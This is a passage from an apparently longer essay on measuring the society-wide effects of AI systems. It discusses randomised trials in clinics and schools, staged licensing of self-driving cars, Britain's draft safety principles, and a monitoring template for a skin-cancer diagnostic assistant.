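Vaccine trials show how researchers can keep learning about a product's effect after the comparison group gets it. Once the Covid vaccines had proved effective, researchers could hardly refuse them to the placebo group. Halloran describes how they can still find out whether protection fades, by comparing people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late. Suppose a vaccine is 90 per cent effective at first, and two groups of equal size received it a year apart. If the recently vaccinated group has 8 cases, an unvaccinated group would have had about 80. If the group vaccinated earlier has 16 cases, its protection has fallen to 80 per cent.

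The same comparison could detect slow harm from AI. Once the comparison group in a trial gets the system, researchers can compare people who have used it for three years with people who have used it for one. Both groups use the same version at the same time, so software improvements don't distort the result. The vaccine calculation assumes that new recipients get the same protection regardless of when they join. The corresponding assumption for AI is that the system affects late starters the same way it affects early starters, which may be false if late starters first learned to do the work without it.

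### Recent trials of AI in clinics and schools

Some field trials of AI now randomise groups of people, but few can measure how some people's use of AI affects others. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. Researchers randomly chose which of 103 clinicians could use an AI assistant while working on patients' electronic records, and experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had access to the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

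This result measures what happened to patients, unlike the error counts from Penda's clinics. The paper calls the trial cluster-randomised because each clinician's patients form a cluster, but clinicians with and without AI worked in the same clinics. If clinicians with AI passed on what they learned, their colleagues would have improved too, making the measured benefit too small. The measured benefit would be too large if clinicians with AI took longer over each patient and left more work to their colleagues. A trial that randomly assigned whole clinics would include both effects.

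Education has more trials of this kind, partly because schools already group students and give examinations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Their instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and students in the AI courses learned more. The students took supervised examinations in person, without AI, so the result can't simply reflect work that the AI did for them.

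Since trials of general chatbots have had mixed results, this one can't predict the effect of buying every student a chatbot subscription.

*One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. During daily remedial sessions that the schools already held, some pupils used Khan Academy, a website with mathematics exercises, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which was set up to coach them without giving answers. Being assigned to the programme raised their mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The estimated gain for a pupil who took part actively all year was 0.14, but a school would see that average gain only if its pupils used the tutor far more than these did. Some of the gain may have come from the exercises rather than the AI.

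Other researchers have assigned whole schools. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) randomised low-income secondary schools in Bogotá to an AI tool that helps mathematics teachers plan lessons for pupils at different levels. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public list of economic experiments, randomised 43 government schools in Rajasthan to revision lessons in which teachers used generative AI. When whole schools are assigned, the results include the effects of teachers borrowing from each other and pupils copying from their friends. The results still leave out competition between schools. If pupils with AI win university places that would have gone to pupils elsewhere, the trial will record a gain even though the number of places hasn't changed.

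Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that American school districts choose AI tools with "almost no infrastructure to evaluate whether any of it is working". An education ministry could run a two-stage trial while gradually introducing a tool. It could offer the tool to a quarter of the pupils in some schools, half in others and everyone in the rest, while a last group of schools waits a year. Comparing pupils without the tool in the first two groups with pupils in the waiting schools would show whether teachers had used the time it saved to help those without it, or had given them less help.

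## Estimating overall effects before and during deployment

A ministry that runs a two-stage trial gets its results a year or more after choosing the tool, and by then teachers may have rewritten their lessons around it. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet foresee which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

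Collingridge wanted people to deal with this by preferring decisions whose mistakes show quickly and are easy to undo. He did not think better forecasting could solve the problem. Forecasts still help show where a mistake would appear first, but a poor forecast does much less damage when someone can still reverse the decision.

### A written causal chain

The method that takes the least work is to write down how the system is supposed to cause each effect, with something to measure at every step. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues recommend that evaluators write this account, called a theory of change, with the people the system will affect. They also ask for a counterfactual describing what would happen without the evaluation, rather than without the system.

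*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a school that worries about teachers relying too much on a chatbot. It suggests tracking how often teachers check that chatbot-written quizzes cover what pupils must learn. The table extends this example into a full chain.

| Step | Indicator | Result that would count against the step |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers let the chatbot draft quizzes | Share of quizzes it drafts | Few teachers use it for this |
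| Teachers stop checking the drafts | Share of drafts they review | They still review nearly all of them |
| Quizzes leave out required topics | Share with a missing topic | No more than in schools without the chatbot |
| Pupils learn less | Scores in an outside examination | No lower than in schools without the chatbot |

Numbers turn the chain into a warning level. Suppose 5 per cent of the quizzes that teachers write themselves leave out a required topic, compared with 15 per cent of the chatbot's drafts. The chatbot drafts 60 per cent of all quizzes, and a teacher who reviews a draft fixes any omission. If teachers review a fraction *r* of the drafts, the percentage of quizzes with a missing topic is

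0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 × (1 − *r*)

This is higher than the original 5 per cent if teachers review fewer than two-thirds of the drafts. The school can measure reviewing within weeks, long before examination results arrive.

Coates's chain from television to divorce had no such checks. Even a chain with indicators covers only the effects somebody thought of. The royal commission, for example, might have drawn up a careful chain that measured dust and missed the effects it didn't foresee. An evaluation therefore also needs an open-ended way for teachers and parents to report things nobody expected.

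### Simulation

A simulation estimates the size of each step and lets the steps affect each other, as when extra cars slow the traffic and the slower traffic then discourages some drivers. Stockholm is a rare case where such forecasts can be compared with what happened. Before the city introduced a congestion charge in 2006, planners used a transport model to predict its effects. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, found that the model had predicted the fall in traffic and the rise in public transport use well enough for planners to design the scheme correctly. The model did considerably better than experts' unaided judgement, but it failed to predict how much less time drivers would spend in queues.

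The Stockholm model had the benefit of decades of data on how people respond to the price and length of a journey, and models of AI usually lack comparable data. Even with such data, transport forecasts are often inaccurate. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) compared forecast and actual use for 210 transport projects. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and traffic on half of the road projects differed from the forecast by more than 20 per cent.

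Language models can simulate users, but they may not react as people do. In the experiment on choosing roads, GPT agents and people responded differently to the same warning, so a city that simulated its drivers with those agents could have predicted a jam on the wrong road. A simulation is probably most useful for finding out which assumption determines the answer. For a robotaxi fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers, that assumption would be the share of trips that are new, which a city could then measure first.

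### CIRCLE and FRAME

Field tests replace some of these assumptions with observations of real users. Two proposals from 2026 describe how to organise them. One of them, CIRCLE, has six stages: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. In the school example, evaluators first ask school leaders, teachers and the community what worries them. They define "over-reliance" more precisely, for example as teachers and pupils deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. They then design tests of it, try the chatbot with a large and varied group, analyse what people did and explain the findings to the school. In the last stage, they monitor the chatbot's use at levels from single pupils to the whole district, and revise the original questions based on what they learn.

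CIRCLE's most useful feature for estimating an overall effect is that it also recruits people who don't use AI and can give their results extra weight. But the paper uses the school only as an illustration and reports no field trial, so there is no evidence yet that the procedure predicts effects better than a simpler pilot would. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than automated tests, and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

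FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, is meant to share that cost. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes two parts that the forum is developing. In the first, a "testing sandbox", thousands of people would work remotely on realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. The software would log whether they used the AI, ignored it, overrode its advice or went back to their old way of working. A script would give the AI the same tasks without any people, so evaluators could see how far real use falls short of ideal use.

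The second part, a "metrics hub", would turn these records into six groups of indicators, covering:

- how much people use the system
- how they fit it into their tasks, including rework and over-reliance
- whether it works equally well for different groups
- early signs of harm
- its value to organisations
- longer-term effects on culture and society

The sandbox seems well suited to the first four. In the forum's hypothetical example, a transport company could learn which decisions its dispatchers still need to check. But a sandbox task won't cause an employer to close a helpline or stop hiring juniors. The forum hopes to detect slow social effects by repeating its studies, though this would mostly reveal changes in the participants, not in the institutions around them.

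### Forecasts that someone scores

Analysts who forecast an overall effect are rarely held to the forecast, because people are debating something else by the time the effect appears. A forecast can be scored if analysts record it as a probability, with a date and a rule for deciding the result. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives a 70 per cent chance that car travel in a city will rise by more than 10 per cent within two years of a robotaxi launch, and another gives 20 per cent. If it does, the first scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second 0.64. Their average scores over fifty such questions would show whose forecasts deserve attention, which a single question can't do reliably.

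Experts' poor forecasting record is a good reason to check forecasts against outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Later forecasting tournaments found that training and practice helped, mostly on questions that would be settled within about a year. This finding is much more encouraging for forecasts of next year's mileage than for forecasts of the supply of senior lawyers in 2045.

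Predicting a system's overall effect on a city requires two forecasts, one with the system and one without it, but only one can be checked against what happens. If ten of twenty candidate cities are randomly chosen to get the system first, forecasters can predict outcomes for both groups and score both predictions against the results.

### Licensing use in stages

Geary and Danks argue that regulators may be unable to learn how much people will use self-driving cars until after approving them. A yes-or-no approval decision is therefore poorly suited to these cars, and Geary and Danks offer three alternatives that a regulator could combine.

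The first is to demand a crash rate well below the human one, to leave room for extra driving. A regulator that expected driving to grow by 20 per cent would have to demand a rate about 17 per cent below the human one, according to the break-even formula. It only has to set the limit once, but it has to guess the growth before there is any evidence.

A regulator could instead approve cars that are slightly safer than people and then allow more of them only as the rate falls. Geary and Danks suggest, as an illustration, licensing another 10,000 cars for each percentage point of improvement. A fixed number per point would not track the risk, because the last few points raise the break-even amount of driving far more than the first. A better limit on the fleet's mileage would be

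permitted miles = human miles replaced × human crash rate / fleet crash rate

This would have limited the fleet in the made-up region to 333 million miles instead of 600 million. If engineers later halved its crash rate to 0.3 per million miles, the limit would rise to 667 million and all 600 million miles would be allowed. The formula's weak point is the number of human miles replaced, which the regulator can't measure directly and would have to estimate from surveys or from cities without the fleet. The formula also leaves out any decline in human driving.

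Geary and Danks's remaining option is to accept some extra crashes for the sake of people who cannot drive, and perhaps to license self-driving cars at first only for blind or disabled passengers. Restricting the licenses this way would keep exposure low and still deliver much of the benefit. As they note, it would also put the risk of an immature technology on people who are already disadvantaged.

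Staged licensing comes closest to what Collingridge wanted, because a regulator can easily reverse a small stage. It works only if each stage lasts long enough for the indicator to show a change. For a fleet of Waymo's size, that takes months for injury crashes and years for deaths.

### Britain's draft safety principles

British law requires self-driving vehicles both to match careful and competent drivers and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's draft Statement of Safety Principles, published in June 2026, relies largely on the first requirement to meet the second. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will therefore improve.

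The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour that an examiner could check in one vehicle, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. Under Principle 6, self-driving vehicles "should improve road safety in Great Britain for all", but its explanation again concerns the individual vehicle, which should minimise risk and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. None of the ten deals with how much people travel or how well the remaining human drivers drive. To support its expectation of safer roads, the department mainly cites Waymo's American crash and insurance records, which give rates per mile.

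The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and notes that collision rates vary by road and that some police forces' records are unreliable. These are good reasons not to make casualty figures a condition of the first authorisation, but weaker reasons for setting no limit on later growth, when there will be more data.

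Monitoring after deployment also covers the road-safety test. The Secretary of State must publish a report on the fleet's performance every year, and the draft says this monitoring will assess how far both of the Act's aims are being met, though it does not yet explain how. Some of the 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, summarised by the Department for Transport, proposed suitable indicators. A couple of respondents wanted the report to include total self-driving mileage. One wanted it to track human driving standards over time, because they were concerned that self-driving vehicles could make people worse drivers. Others suggested recording whether the vehicles put people off walking, cycling and public transport. Together, these indicators would cover induced use, deskilling and the switch from safer modes.

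National casualty totals would be a poor measure of how self-driving vehicles affect road safety. About 30,000 people a year are killed or seriously injured on British roads. If self-driving vehicles took over 1 per cent of the mileage at half the usual risk, they would prevent about 150 of those casualties, which is less than the total typically varies by chance. The government also aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65 per cent by 2035 through a wider road safety strategy. If its other measures alone would have cut casualties from an index of 100 to 35, and the actual figure is 38, the vehicles may have made the roads more dangerous even though casualties fell. The yearly report would need to compare places that get the vehicles early with similar places that get them later.

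The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the final version would come before it for approval in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

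Passengers may be riding in self-driving cars before the full framework starts. According to UK Parliament's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2026), the government laid regulations in April for a separate permit system. In London, a permit also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, which may consider whether a service fits the mayor's transport strategy. This gives the city a way, missing from the national principles, to weigh congestion and the loss of passengers from buses.

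In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee found considerable uncertainty about the claimed benefits and was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads. The committee wants TfL's guidance on consent, which has no publication date yet, to require clear plans for sharing data. TfL could ask for monthly mileage from the first day of service, and should record how people travel before then, because it can't collect that baseline later.

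### Objections to judging by overall effects

One complaint is that claims about effects on society can't be proved wrong. If a predicted harm fails to appear, those who predicted it can say that it needs more time or that something else masked it. Laying out the predicted chain of events with indicators and dates makes the early steps testable. If teachers are still reviewing nearly every quiz after two years, that route to worse teaching is not operating, and whoever proposed it should say so. Indicators and dates help much less with a claim such as a permanent loss of human control over society, because the early indicators could all move as predicted without the final step ever happening.

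Critics can also say that an analyst can reach any verdict they like, without falsifying anything, by choosing which effects to count and for how long. Suppose a system causes 100 extra injuries a year for three years while people adjust to it, and prevents 50 a year after that. It breaks even at the end of year nine, so it has done net harm after five years and net good after ten.

Medicine had a similar problem, and reduced it by making researchers register their main outcome before a trial. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when registration had become standard, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, but the drop is large enough to suggest that freedom to choose the outcome had affected the results. An analyst of an AI system can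 likewise register the effects to be measured, the time span and the comparison group. Registration stops people from changing these choices after seeing the data, but the original choices could still be biased, so it helps if supporters and critics of the system agree on the design. Error rates per use also depend on such choices, as the two human benchmarks for San Francisco showed.

No measurement can settle how to weigh different harms and benefits. In the made-up region, the fleet brought 400 million miles of new travel and 160 more injury crashes, or one extra crash for every 2.5 million new miles. If the average new trip is 5 miles, that is one extra crash for every 500,000 new trips. Whether the trips are worth it depends partly on whether they take disabled people to work or spare commuters a short walk to the station, and partly on how much a society thinks a stranger's injury should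 count against them. Geary and Danks think regulators should decide such questions only after substantial public discussion. Analysts can improve that discussion by reporting the tradeoff directly, for example as trips per crash, instead of combining harms and benefits into a single score.

The most serious practical objection is that people die while a safer system waits for approval. The Department for Transport argues that a standard above careful and competent driving would delay self-driving vehicles that could save lives. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) used simulations to compare allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Over the long run, the early start saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of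 thousands more. Geary and Danks object that the report mainly emphasises cases where total driving stays flat or falls.

Whether a trial is better than a full launch depends on how likely the system is to do harm and how easily people could reverse the launch. Suppose a system would either prevent or cause 100 deaths a year for ten years. The country can launch it everywhere now, or try it in a tenth of the country for one year and then either expand or stop. If the system works, the trial would prevent 90 fewer deaths than a full launch. If it does harm and a full launch is irreversible, the trial would avoid 990 deaths. The trial is then the better choice if the chance of harm is above about 8 per cent. But if the country could stop a full launch after a year, the trial would avoid only 90 deaths, and would be the better choice only if the chance of harm were above 50 per cent.

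This assumes a year is enough to find out, which it often isn't. Still, it shows when the objection is right. Waiting is hard to justify for a system that is probably beneficial and easy to withdraw, such as a dashboard warning light, but much easier to justify for one that will lead hospitals to stop training people.

### A template for a diagnostic assistant

A hypothetical health region of a million people plans to give its family doctors an AI assistant for judging whether a skin mark could be cancer. Half of the practices, chosen at random, will start first while the rest wait. Before any practice starts, the region publishes this table. The thresholds are illustrative.

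| Claim | Indicator | Comparison group | Threshold | Action if crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors spot more cancers | Share of skin cancers referred at the first visit | Waiting practices | Gain of less than 2 percentage points after a year | Don't extend to the waiting practices |
| Extra referrals don't delay urgent patients | Days from urgent referral to hospital appointment | Similar regions without the assistant | Wait grows by 5 days more than elsewhere | Restrict use to marks that have changed, and add clinics |
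| Doctors keep their skill | Score on 50 stored images without AI, twice a year | Doctors in waiting practices, with scores from before the launch | Score falls 5 points further | Pause expansion, schedule unaided practice and retest in three months |
| Updates don't spread a new error | Missed cancers in 5,000 stored images, by skin tone and type of cancer | Previous version | Misses rise by a tenth in any group | Keep the previous version |
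| Fewer people develop advanced cancer | Late-stage melanomas per 100,000 residents, including people who never saw a doctor with the assistant | Areas served by waiting practices | Rate is higher by more than chance would explain | Stop expansion and investigate, then withdraw if the harm is confirmed |

The region has to compare its hospital delays with those of other regions, because the practices using the assistant and the practices still waiting for it send patients to the same hospital. If the assistant doubled referrals, patients from both groups would wait longer, and a comparison between the groups would not show the added delay.

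The last row matters most to patients and is the hardest to measure. A region this size might have 30 late-stage melanomas a year, or 15 in each half. A study needs about 350 cases in the comparison group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, and this region would take more than 20 years to collect them. Twenty-four similar regions could do so in one year if they used the same table and pooled their results, although an effect on late-stage cancer might take longer to appear. Until then, the region has to act on the earlier rows. With 100 doctors in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 3 points in the skill test, so a 5-point fall would be a usable warning within months.

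The region also has to be able to carry out the actions. If the hospital cuts its skin clinics because the assistant is expected to reduce demand, withdrawing the assistant would leave patients with nowhere to go. The contract should therefore keep those clinics funded until the waiting practices have used the assistant and the pooled results are available.
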